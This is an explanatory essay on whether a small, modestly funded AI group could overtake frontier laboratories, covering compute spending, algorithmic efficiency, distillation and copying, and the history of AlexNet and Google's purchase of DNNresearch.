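# Could a small group overtake the large AI laboratories, and what would that mean for who controls AI?

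## What the question is, and how large the spending gap is

A handful of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and each spends billions of dollars a year on computing hardware. In 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, said it was "totally hopeless" for a team with $10 million to compete. The question is whether a group spending tens of millions of dollars a year could find a better method and reach some AI capability before laboratories that spend hundreds or thousands of times more. If so, money and hardware are a poor guide to who will control AI, and a government that watches only the largest companies could miss a smaller group that overtakes them.

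Altman was answering a question at an Economic Times event in Delhi from Rajan Anandan, a venture capitalist who had once run Google in India. Anandan asked whether an Indian startup could build a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many uses. In Analytics Drift's wording, he had in mind three very good engineers with "not 100, but USD 10 million each", so the sum may have been nearer $30 million than the $10 million of later retellings. According to CoinGape's *Tech Mahindra CEO takes up Sam Altman’s challenge*, which has the fullest version of the reply, Altman said that it was "totally hopeless to compete with us on training foundation models", that his listeners shouldn't try, and that "it's your job to like try anyway". He said he believed both things. On a visit to India in February 2025, he suggested that people had perhaps taken the remark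 out of context, according to Storyboard18's *Sam Altman clarifies AI cost remarks, says low-cost LLMs are now doable*. He still thought it expensive to stay at the frontier of pre-trained models, which have completed only the long first phase of training on a large body of text.

By then many people thought events had refuted Altman. TRT World concluded that his remark was challenged by the achievements of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that claimed to have built a model for under $6 million. But that figure was the cost of one training run, while Anandan had asked about a team's whole budget. DeepSeek's results were also comparable to those of OpenAI's latest models, not beyond what OpenAI could already achieve.

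### Four claims that people run together

A frontier laboratory is a developer whose best general models are among the most capable at the time. The claim that a small group can compete with one may mean any of four things.

The weakest claim is that the small group can match the frontier later, which happens often. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from the research institute Epoch AI, gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. Within seven months of its release, a small team of academics came fairly close to reproducing it, although DeepMind had published only limited information.

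Another claim is that a small group can match the frontier cheaply. In July 2026 the Beijing startup Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and promised performance close to that of Anthropic's Fable 5, then perhaps the most powerful publicly available model. Gordon (2026) reported in *China’s Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs* that a million tokens of output (roughly 750,000 words) cost $15 from Kimi K3 and $50 from Fable 5. But a low price is weak evidence of a low development cost, because Chinese developers also accept thinner margins to win market share.

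The third claim is that the small group can lead on one narrow task, such as proving a certain kind of theorem, with a system that does what no frontier laboratory's system can yet do. The fourth is that it can lead on general capability, with a system that is ahead across most of the work people want from AI. Only these last two claims amount to overtaking. Altman was talking about foundation models, so a narrow lead would not prove him wrong.

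From here on, a capability lead means being first to reach a stated level on a stated task, with the date and measure specified. The measure is part of the definition because a model's rank can depend on it. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked among the top three on the company's own benchmarks and first on one independent ranking, by Arena.AI. Moonshot therefore had a lead on that ranking that month and had come close on the other measures.

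The difference between matching and overtaking also affects which methods can help. Epoch AI's essay lists three ways a laboratory with little hardware can get more out of it: invent better algorithms and improve its data faster than its rivals, copy their inventions, or train its model on the outputs of theirs, which is called distillation. Copying and distillation mainly help a laboratory catch up, because both require a rival that is already ahead. Only faster invention could let it overtake, although a group that has caught up cheaply can start inventing from a better position.

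### What a laboratory's money buys

The largest expense is compute, which means the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system, or the hardware that supplies it. Calculation is measured in FLOP, and one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. Laboratories do most of this arithmetic on graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar chips, which perform many operations at once. Cloud companies rent out GPUs by the hour. In a training run, software repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until the model performs well. The size of a run is the number of FLOP it uses.

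When people ask what a model cost, they usually mean the final training run, which produces the version the company releases. Most research compute goes to other work, including testing ideas at small and then larger scales, generating synthetic training data, carrying out what Epoch AI calls "derisking runs" to prepare for the final run, and training models that are never released. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the share spent on final runs at three companies. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which final runs took about $500 million, or 9.6%. For two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, they compared the compute spending each had disclosed before its stock-market listing with the estimated cost of the models it released a quarter later. Final runs came to 22.6%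 of $141 million at MiniMax and 12.3% of $216 million at Z.ai.

These shares are rough. MiniMax's depends heavily on one video model whose training may have cost from $5 million to $51 million, and Z.ai's total leaves out company-owned hardware. The shares also measure dollars, not computation, and a dollar spent on experiments buys fewer FLOP than a dollar spent on final training, because chips sit idle between experiments and while people look for bugs. Still, at all three companies, final training accounted for less than a quarter of spending on research compute.

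So the price of a final training run is only part of what a model costs to develop, and the total can rise even when the final run gets cheaper. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, GPT-5 took less compute in its final run than its predecessor GPT-4.5 but probably more over its whole development, because OpenAI's spending on research compute was on course to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

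This point matters more for a group that wants to overtake the large laboratories than for one that wants to match them. Denain and Wu observe that a competitor who learns what works at the frontier could repeat the result for a fraction of the original cost, because it can skip much of the exploration. A group that wants to be first has to pay for its own failed experiments, at least on the new part of its method, because there is no earlier result to repeat. But the evidence that followers save money this way is limited. MiniMax's higher share for final runs fits the idea, while Z.ai's share does not.

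Laboratories also pay for inference, which means running finished models for users. OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly equally between research and serving around a billion users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic puts a larger share into research. It spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. According to calculations in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), $2.38 billion of that went to serving paying customers, at most $640 million to free access, and at least $5.93 billion to training, research and internal use. A small group with no customers has no inference costs, so the gap in research compute is smaller than the gap in total spending. But the group also has no inference revenue and must rely on its investors' money.

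Laboratories also spend money on people and data. Epoch AI estimates that an early-career research scientist at OpenAI or Anthropic earns around $350,000 a year, and senior researchers can earn far more. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reported that Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026. Data costs money when a laboratory licenses text or pays specialists to write and grade examples. When a laboratory uses a model to generate data, the cost counts as compute.

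### Spending at the end of 2026

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. Press reports had put its 2025 cloud compute bill at $16 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Brockman's figure dates from the spring and may now be too low. In December, The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reported that spending had accelerated sharply in the second half of the year. Cash burn is money going out minus money coming in, so adding the $45 billion burn to the $35 billion of revenue reported in Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (2026) gives total spending of about $80 billion for 2026. Both the burn and revenue figures come from press reports, not published accounts. OpenAI also raised the long-range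 compute target it gave investors from about $600 billion in February to $856 billion in July, according to Stan's *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026).

Anthropic's figures are firmer, because the company had to file them with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it listed its shares in November. Compute and infrastructure cost it $18.8 billion from January to September 2026, more than half of its $34.5 billion in operating expenses, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) puts about $10 billion of that in the third quarter, which is a rate of about $40 billion a year. Part of the increase reflects higher prices, since half of the quarter's bill was for capacity on short-term contracts, which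 Anthropic says costs significantly more than capacity under multi-year deals. The company has also committed to about $895.4 billion of future spending, mostly on compute and infrastructure, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026).

Epoch AI found that capital expenditure by the large technology firms that build the data centres was growing by about 70% a year, and expected all capital expenditure on AI to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026. Adding this to the laboratories' spending would count some of it twice, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of the same hardware. Not all of it is for frontier AI, either. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but its laboratory, Google DeepMind, probably used less than half of that.

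The groups described as "small" have widely different budgets. Anandan's three engineers would have had $10 million to $30 million in total. MiniMax and Z.ai, which are small only in comparison with the American laboratories, spend $141 million and $216 million a year on research compute alone.

### The example group

The example group is an imagined team of 40 people that spends $50 million a year, half of it on compute. The other half, $625,000 per person, has to cover salaries, data, offices and everything else. The team could pay all 40 people what a junior researcher earns at OpenAI and have $11 million left over, but it couldn't win a bidding war for famous researchers.

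At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, and with each GPU doing 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, a year's compute works out as follows:

$25 million ÷ $2 per GPU-hour = 12.5 million GPU-hours

12.5 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second = 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This is the output of about 1,400 GPUs running day and night. The group spends one fifth of it, 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, on its largest run, which costs $5 million. That share is similar to those at MiniMax and Z.ai. The run is close in size to the 4 × 10^24 FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for DeepSeek-R1, the model that startled investors in early 2025.

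Both assumptions lean in the group's favour. The rate of 4 × 10^14 is about 40% of the theoretical peak of an H100, the Nvidia chip the industry uses as a yardstick. Denain and Wu assumed 15% to 35% for ordinary training, though on H800s, which have the same peak speed but slower memory and connections. They assumed a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour in March 2026. Epoch AI estimated that prices had risen about 30% in 2026 by May, but in December The Information was reporting unsold servers and falling rental rates. At $2.60 an hour, the year's total would drop to about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. With the highest price and lowest utilisation in Denain and Wu's ranges, it would be about 4.5 × 10^24, a quarter of the assumed figure. That would be a real loss to the group, but small compared with its gap with the frontier.

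Epoch AI has estimated how much hardware five frontier developers used at the end of 2025, measured in H100 equivalents. The last column below shows each estimate divided by the example group's total of about 1,400.

| Developer | H100 equivalents, December 2025 | 90% range | Multiple of the example group |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | about 1,200 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | about 1,100 |
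| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | about 830 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | about 700 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | about 430 |

These multiples are a year old and almost certainly too low now. In May, Epoch AI cited forecasts implying that OpenAI's and Anthropic's hardware would grow about fourfold during 2026. At that rate, OpenAI would end the year with nearly 5,000 times the example group's hardware.

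OpenAI's $50 billion is 2,000 times the example group's $25 million, and Anthropic's third-quarter spending rate is about 1,600 times as large. The fairest comparison leaves out the cost of serving customers, since the group has none. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent at a rate of about $12 billion a year on training, research and internal use, nearly 500 times the group's compute budget. The gap is smaller for final training runs alone. OpenAI spent $500 million on them in 2024, spread over several models, which is 100 times the cost of the group's largest run.

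## How much better the small group's method would have to be

A better method can make up for having less hardware. If a new way of training reaches a given capability with a tenth of the compute, a group using it can match one that has ten times the hardware but uses the old method. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* expresses this as effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in compute efficiency. Compute efficiency is the capability a method yields from a given amount of compute.

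An improvement that both sides use multiplies both sides and cancels out. What matters for overtaking is the private multiplier, the factor by which one developer's method is more compute-efficient than what its rivals have. A small group overtakes a large laboratory when

small group's private multiplier × small group's compute > large laboratory's compute

The example group's largest run uses 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Grok 4, which xAI (now SpaceXAI) released in July 2025, took an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about 140 times as much. The group's method would therefore have to get the same result with less than 1/140 of the compute.

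That number is rough. The group could cut the gap to a factor of about 28 by putting its whole year's compute into one run, but would then have none left for the experiments that might lead it to the method. Epoch AI thinks Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size, so a smaller multiplier might be enough to match it. But a group that starts now has to beat the models that laboratories release next, not one from mid-2025.

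### Why shared progress is not enough

Methods improve every year and many of the improvements spread, so the group could reach Grok 4's level without inventing anything. How long this would take depends on how fast the compute needed for a fixed capability falls, and estimates of that rate differ widely.

The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls about threefold a year, based on data from 2012 to 2023 that cover only pre-training, the first phase of training. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, has published much higher figures for 2023 to 2025 that also include later training. For each of several scores on a capability index, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might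 Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) fits a line through the models that reached the score with less training compute than any earlier model. The median line gives a 16-fold fall a year, and an average weighted by the author's judgement gives a 60-fold fall.

Epoch AI's review of the literature concludes only that pre-training efficiency improves "several times per year", which the table below represents as a factor of 6 per year. Epoch AI's best guess for all training together is a factor of 10 per year. The waiting time in years is the logarithm of 140 divided by the logarithm of the yearly factor.

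| Yearly fall in compute needed | Basis | Time for the example group to reach Grok 4's level |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Ho and colleagues | 4.5 years |
| 6 times | illustrative value for "several times" | 2.8 years |
| 10 times | Epoch AI, best guess | 2.1 years |
| 16 times | MIRI, median | 1.8 years |
| 60 times | MIRI, weighted average | 1.2 years |

All of these rates are uncertain. Epoch AI gives an 80% range of 2 to 50 times a year, which would put the wait between 15 months and seven years. Developers often don't disclose training compute, and models soon score too close to the maximum on a benchmark for it to track further progress. The statistical models also make strong assumptions. An earlier paper by Epoch AI's reviewer assumed that all laboratories have equally good software at any given time, which he now calls clearly false. Parker Whitfill has argued that the true growth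 rate might be as much as nine times slower than that paper's estimate. MIRI's author expects about 20 times over the next year, with an 80% range of 2 to 200. On the forum LessWrong, where MIRI's essay also appeared in full, one commenter found a yearly fall of 16 to 26 times reasonable for the cost of reaching a benchmark score, but thought it overstated catch-up algorithmic progress.

Even at the fastest rate, the group would only catch up to where xAI was in July 2025, the fixed target in the table, and xAI can use the same improvements. If methods improve threefold a year for 4.5 years, a laboratory that buys no new hardware also ends up with 140 times its former effective compute, so its lead over the group is as large as before. Epoch AI credits much of the measured progress to better training data, including data that other models generated, so some of that progress depends on another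 developer being ahead.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe this as two effects of the same improvement. The access effect is that a given performance costs less over time. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given sum buys more performance over time. In their notation, a developer that invests i dollars gets performance

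p = f_a(f_h(i))

where f_h converts dollars into operations and f_a converts operations into performance. Hardware progress improves f_h and algorithmic progress improves f_a. If everyone has the same two functions, and performance always rises with investment, the largest investor has the best model at every date. It is therefore the first to cross whatever threshold a new capability requires. By the time a smaller developer can afford that capability, the large one has moved on.

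Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that developers don't have equal access to improvements, but the inequalities they discuss mostly favour large investors. Leading laboratories attract top researchers, several frontier companies or their partners design their own chips, and developers publish less than they used to. OpenAI described GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing about GPT-4's in 2023.

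Their argument is weakest where compute isn't the main obstacle. AlphaFold, DeepMind's first protein-structure system, needed about 10^20 FLOP, a thousandth or less of what GPT-3 needed in the same year. A small group could afford many runs of that size. The large investor's advantage also shrinks when performance on a task has a ceiling. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so extra spending can add almost nothing.

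### Whether the gap closes by itself

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that language models in general face something like a ceiling. They measure a model by its loss, which is lower the better the model predicts the next token in a text. Earlier research on scaling laws, the regular relationships between compute and performance, gives them the formula

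L(C) = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

where C is training compute in FLOP. The 1.7 is a floor that no amount of compute can remove. The rest of the loss shrinks as compute grows, but slowly: halving it takes about 90 times as much compute.

They then imagine two developers that each start with $1,000, enough for 10^20 FLOP. Every year hardware gives both of them 1.4 times as much computation per dollar, and algorithms make that computation 2.8 times as effective. One developer keeps its budget at $1,000, so its effective compute grows 3.9-fold a year. The other also spends about 3.6 times more each year, so its effective compute grows 14-fold. After t years, the difference in loss is

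1070 × [(3.9^t × 10^20)^(−0.155) − (14^t × 10^20)^(−0.155)]

The difference starts at zero, grows while the richer developer pulls ahead, and shrinks again as both approach the floor. With these values it peaks at about 0.20 after 3.3 years. By the tenth year it is down to 0.09, although the richer developer is then spending about 340,000 times as much. Murray puts the peak at "roughly five years" in *The rise of smaller 'meek models' could democratize AI systems*, but that doesn't follow from the paper's equation and stated values. An older version of the scaling law, with slower returns to compute, moves the peak to about ten years.

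The formula gives a loss of about 1.87 for the example group's largest run and 1.78 for a run of Grok 4's size, so a 140-fold difference in compute changes the loss by only 0.09. To close even this small difference by method alone, the group would need a method that lowers the loss as much as using 140 times the compute would. In the two-developer model, the gap narrows until the poorer developer is very close to the richer one, but the poorer developer never overtakes it.

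Gundlach and colleagues' evidence from actual AI models is mixed. The best model at roughly a given price per token had moved closer to the best model overall. But when they used parameter count as a stand-in for training compute, the gap seemed constant or growing, and they call those data inconclusive. They also say their theoretical model may not hold when developers train on AI-generated data or use reinforcement learning, in which an AI model learns from the results of its own attempts. An AI model trained in these ways is no longer just imitating a fixed body of human text, so the floor may not apply.

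In July 2026 several of the same researchers qualified the result. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows that whether the gap closes depends on how one measures capability. The researchers call a measure "meek" if the difference between the two developers goes to zero in the long run, and "mighty" if it doesn't. Any measure with an upper limit is meek, because both developers eventually get close to the limit. Under some mild conditions on its growth, an unbounded measure is meek only if it grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which itself grows very slowly.

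The same skill can have a measure of each kind. The percentage of tasks that a coding model completes correctly stops at 100, so it is meek. The length of task that it can complete with a fixed chance of success has no such limit. If a task consists of n independent steps, and the model fails at each with a small probability ε, the longest task that it finishes with probability q is roughly

n = −ln(q) ÷ ε

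Halving the error rate therefore doubles the length of task a model can do. If errors fall in proportion to the part of the loss above the floor, as Fogelson and colleagues assume, the example group's model would make errors about 2.1 times as often as a model from a Grok 4-sized training run, and could do tasks about half as long. The ratio between the task lengths keeps growing as long as the compute gap does.

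The right measure depends on what people need. A cheap phone can now beat the world chess champion, so a stronger engine matters little for beating humans, though it matters a great deal against another engine.

Fogelson and colleagues add that some rewards, such as a contract that goes to the best model, depend only on rank. The developer with more compute can keep winning these rewards even when its advantage is tiny. A capability lead, meaning being first to a stated level, also depends on rank, so convergence alone never produces one. They also warn that the gap can widen for a long time before it closes.

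### How large private advantages have been

The remaining question is how large a private multiplier real developers have achieved. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with their training compute and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They fitted the equation

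log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 × log10(compute) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

The log-odds are the logarithm of the score divided by the remaining distance to 100%, after a correction for guessing. The period effect measures progress that the whole field shares. The developer effect measures what one company does better than others in general, and the model effect is whatever remains. An effect of 0.79 is worth ten times the compute, so dividing an effect by 0.79 and raising 10 to the result converts it into a compute factor.

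Shared progress amounted to a factor of 7.5 between the first and last of the study's three periods. The developer factors ranged from 2.3 for DeepSeek to about 61 for Microsoft and Nvidia. This is good evidence that some companies get much more out of their compute than others, but 61 is not a lead over the frontier, because Mertens and colleagues compare every company with a group of small developers. OpenAI's factor was about 10, so Microsoft's advantage over OpenAI was only about sixfold, and the uncertainty on OpenAI's figure is large. Part of a developer's factor may also come from using stronger models as teachers. Mertens and colleagues count teacher models as part of the "secret sauce", and Epoch AI mentions Microsoft's Phi series as an example of what synthetic data can do.

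Private technique mattered much less for the best models. The best model in the first period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 30% on MMLU-Pro, and the best in the last was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 85%. Compute accounted for 77% of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's. By the study's figures, GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much training compute, enough by itself to explain the whole improvement. Across all 809 models, most of which were far from the frontier, compute explained only 32% of the variation in scores and developer effects explained 14%.

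The frontier result depends on uncertain data. OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's training compute, so the study relies on an outside estimate of about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, eight times the estimate used here for Grok 4. When Mertens and colleagues left out all models whose compute estimates came from that source, the best remaining model was DeepSeek-V3, and compute still contributed about twice as much to the improvement as shared progress did. A more serious limit is that they excluded reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and have become standard at the frontier. Adding back the ten excluded models made progress at the top less dependent on compute, though compute remained the largest factor.

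Individual models varied more than the company averages suggest. After allowing for developer and date, a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as compute-efficient as one at the 10th. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the difference was 186-fold. That is larger than the example group's 140-fold gap, although it compares good models with poor ones rather than with a frontier laboratory's best. The wider spread in mathematics fits the idea that specialising in one subject can make up for far more compute than a generally better method can.

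The transformer, the design behind today's large language models, is another example of how much compute a great invention can save. Ho and colleagues estimated that its introduction was equivalent to about seven times more compute, or nearly two years of ordinary algorithmic progress. The gain may have been larger. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The estimated advantage was 77-fold at the scale of training runs in 2017. Even a group that had kept the transformer to itself that year would have fallen short of a factor of 140.

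The same comparison shows that an improvement's multiplier can grow with the size of the training run. If the experiments' trend continues to 10^23 FLOP, the total gain from the LSTM to the modern transformer exceeds 20,000-fold. Epoch AI calls this a heroic extrapolation, since the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and at less than 10^17 for the LSTMs. Most of the gain came from the transformer and from a later discovery about how to divide compute between a model's size and its training data. Other changes, such as the choice of optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), seem to have been worth about the same at every scale. Mertens and colleagues found no statistically significant change in returns to compute during their study period. But their data begin in late 2022, long after transformers had replaced LSTMs, so they could not have detected the effect of that switch.

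A small group could benefit from a method whose gains grow with scale, since its largest run, at 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, would be 36 times the scale of that extrapolation. But a large laboratory that learned of the method could apply it at 140 times the group's scale and gain even more. The method might also look unremarkable in the small experiments that the group can run. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that a team at the University of Chicago's XLab reviewed the literature, ran small-scale tests, and found that the largest algorithmic advances had required large amounts of compute to develop and validate.

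### Distilling, copying and inventing

In its April 2026 essay, Epoch AI considered how much distilling, copying and inventing could each make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. The example group's disadvantage is far greater, but it could use the same three approaches.

Distillation has the clearest benefit. DeepSeek trained smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family on outputs of its own reasoning model, R1. Without distillation, the small models would have needed orders of magnitude more pre-training compute to perform as well on MATH, a set of competition problems. On GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science questions, the saving was only several-fold. As evidence about capability across many subjects, Epoch AI also cites Olmo 3, an open model that outperformed the best open models of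 its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of how Olmo 3 was made, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving. OpenAI's "mini" models may have several times fewer parameters than the models they come from, and people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. Epoch AI guesses from this patchy evidence that distillation gives a several-fold saving across a broad set of capabilities.

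Distilling a model takes little data. About 4 billion tokens were enough to distil R1. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of taking at least 10 million exchanges from its Claude models, which might come to 100 billion tokens.

If the example group saved a factor of six, its gap of 140 would fall to about 23. But smaller models learn less of what the stronger model can do. On AIME, a mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8%, its 32-billion-parameter student 72.6% and its 1.5-billion-parameter student 28.9%. Distilled models may also do well on popular benchmarks but worse elsewhere, especially where they need to recall many facts. A laboratory can deny the group access to its best model by keeping it private or selling it only to selected customers. And to reason well in many situations, a model usually needs large-scale reinforcement learning, and the group would have to pay for that training.

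The group could also start from an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify. Pilz and colleagues point out that releasing parameters lets others avoid the cost of training. The original developer's compute is then added to the group's own in the condition. But every rival can download the same model, so the group still needs an advantage of its own.

Copying a method takes fewer resources than discovering it. After OpenAI announced o1, the first reasoning model, several laboratories produced their own within months, some with several times less training compute. Epoch AI has heard, though only by word of mouth, that Anthropic did so in about two weeks. But copies are not always as good. RoseTTAFold, the academic reproduction of AlphaFold 2, used perhaps half the compute and scored 80.3% on a measure of structural accuracy, compared with 90.2% for the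 original.

A copier also loses time. If its training run takes three months, the leader has three more months to improve. Large laboratories can copy small ones too, especially easily when the small ones publish their models and methods. Economists have measured how much companies benefit from each other's research, and Epoch AI cites one finding that a 10% increase in research spending by similar firms raises a company's market value by 2% to 3%. That isn't directly comparable with compute efficiency, but an effect of that size gives little support for a tenfold advantage.

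The small group's remaining option is to invent a better method, and having little compute may help. It has to look for savings, and it can risk an unusual method because a failed run costs it less. A laboratory with a very large run at stake has more reason to keep using methods it knows.

Epoch AI nonetheless thinks that large laboratories are more likely to find the best methods, because they can run more experiments and pay researchers more. A junior researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic earns roughly twice as much as one at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. The large laboratories' advantage may also grow as AI systems do more of the research, since a laboratory with more compute can run more of these systems. OpenAI and Google, which had plenty of compute, developed modern transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. A smaller group might have been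 able to make these discoveries with less compute. Epoch AI doesn't rule out that a similar breakthrough could overcome a tenfold gap, but its one possible example is reasoning models, which OpenAI invented.

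## Two times a smaller group did overtake: AlexNet and GPT-3

In 2012 three people at the University of Toronto built the most accurate image classifier in the world, and in 2020 OpenAI built the most capable large language model. Both times, Google had far more money and hardware.

To overtake, a small group needs a private multiplier large enough to make up for its rival's greater compute on the same problem. These cases seem to contradict that condition only if we count all of the rival's compute. Google's total budget in 2012 is little evidence of how hard anyone there was trying to win an image-recognition contest. The useful comparison is between the small group's effort and the largest effort a richer rival was making on that problem.

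### Three people and two graphics cards

The Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li and her collaborators completed ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million labelled pictures, in 2009. A yearly contest, first held in 2010, gave entrants about 1.2 million of these pictures, in 1,000 categories, to train their programs. A program could offer five labels for each test picture, and its top-5 error was the share of pictures for which all five were wrong.

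The best top-5 error in the ImageNet contest was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, reported 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up, a team from the University of Tokyo. The organisers' account, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), gives the Toronto team's error as 16.4% with only the contest's own data, so extra training pictures account for about one point of the lead. Even 16.4% was about three years ahead of the trend, though two earlier contests may be too few to establish a trend. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* concludes that the jump was worth no more than ten years of earlier progress.

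The winning program, later called AlexNet after Alex Krizhevsky, was a deep convolutional network. A convolutional network slides small filters over a picture and learns the filters' values from examples. Early layers learn to detect edges and patches of colour, and later layers combine these into larger patterns. Because it uses each filter across the whole picture, the network has far fewer parameters to learn than one in which every unit connects to every other. AlexNet had eight layers, five of them convolutional, and 60 million parameters.

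Yann LeCun had used convolutional networks to read handwritten numbers decades before AlexNet. In 2011 DanNet, a Swiss laboratory's convolutional network that, like AlexNet, ran on graphics processors, won four image-recognition contests (Hsu, 2025, *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*). But those contests used smaller datasets, and the results didn't persuade the field.

Several techniques made it practical for the Toronto team to train a large network on a large labelled dataset using graphics processors. Krizhevsky wrote very fast code for running convolutions on these processors. A simpler formula for each neuron's output, max(0, x), let a small test network reach a given training error six times faster than it did with the usual formula. A method called dropout switched off half the neurons in some layers at random during training, which kept the network from merely memorising its examples.

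The final training took five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580s, gaming cards with 3 gigabytes of memory each, in a computer in Krizhevsky's bedroom at his parents' house. At full theoretical speed, the two cards could have done only about 1.5 × 10^18 FLOP in that time, less than a millionth of the example group's largest run. But Krizhevsky spent a year adjusting and retraining the network, long enough for more than 60 such runs.

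### Why richer companies had not done it

The main reason was that the experts thought neural networks wouldn't work. In a prologue to the reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, the three inventors recall that most computer vision researchers believed people had to design a vision system by hand, using a detailed understanding of the task. The field's leading conference rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators because it used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design such a system. A company that wanted to win the ImageNet contest would probably have hired people who held this view.

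Few companies were trying anyway. The organisers list 21 entries for 2010 to 2012. IBM, NEC and Xerox took part in some of them, but Google and Microsoft took part in none. In 2012, Toronto's team of three beat five teams that were about as small, with three to seven named members each.

Google was making a much larger effort on a related problem. In 2012 its researchers used 16,000 processor cores in 1,000 machines to train a neural network with about a billion connections, which became famous for learning to recognise cats from YouTube videos. That network learned mostly from unlabelled pictures and ran on ordinary processors, while the Toronto team used labelled pictures and graphics cards in one desktop computer. This is the part of the story that most resembles a private multiplier, although the two projects had different aims and no single test compares them fairly.

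The Toronto team's lead lasted a year. The team had published its method and released its code for running the network on graphics cards, and in 2013 the vast majority of entries were deep convolutional networks. The winner was a startup called Clarifai, with an error of 11.7%, and its entry named one contributor, Matthew Zeiler. Another entrant, Andrew Howard, worked alone and reached 13.6%, while a joint team from Microsoft Research and the Harbin Institute of Technology reached 16.1%.

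The large companies then caught up. Google's GoogLeNet won in 2014 with an error rate of 6.7%, though a group at Oxford was close behind with 7.3%. Microsoft's ResNet won in 2015 and was the first to beat the roughly 5% error rate of a trained person. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives ResNet's error rate as 3.57%.

### The sale of DNNresearch

By the time of those later contests, Google had bought the Toronto team. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) reports that the Chinese internet company Baidu first offered Geoffrey Hinton and his two students $12 million to join it. Hinton declined, but the offer made him wonder what they were worth, and he decided to hold an auction.

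The three had incorporated as DNNresearch in 2012. Hinton later explained that a buyer would pay about ten times as much for a company as an employer would pay in salaries, according to TeamDay's *Hinton & Jeff Dean*, a summary of an interview with him. Google, Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind, then an independent startup in London, bid for the company in an auction at a Lake Tahoe casino during a research conference. DeepMind soon dropped out. Microsoft left when the price passed $30 million, came back at $37 million and left again. Hinton and his students stopped the auction at $44 million, while the bids were still rising, because they wanted to work for Google.

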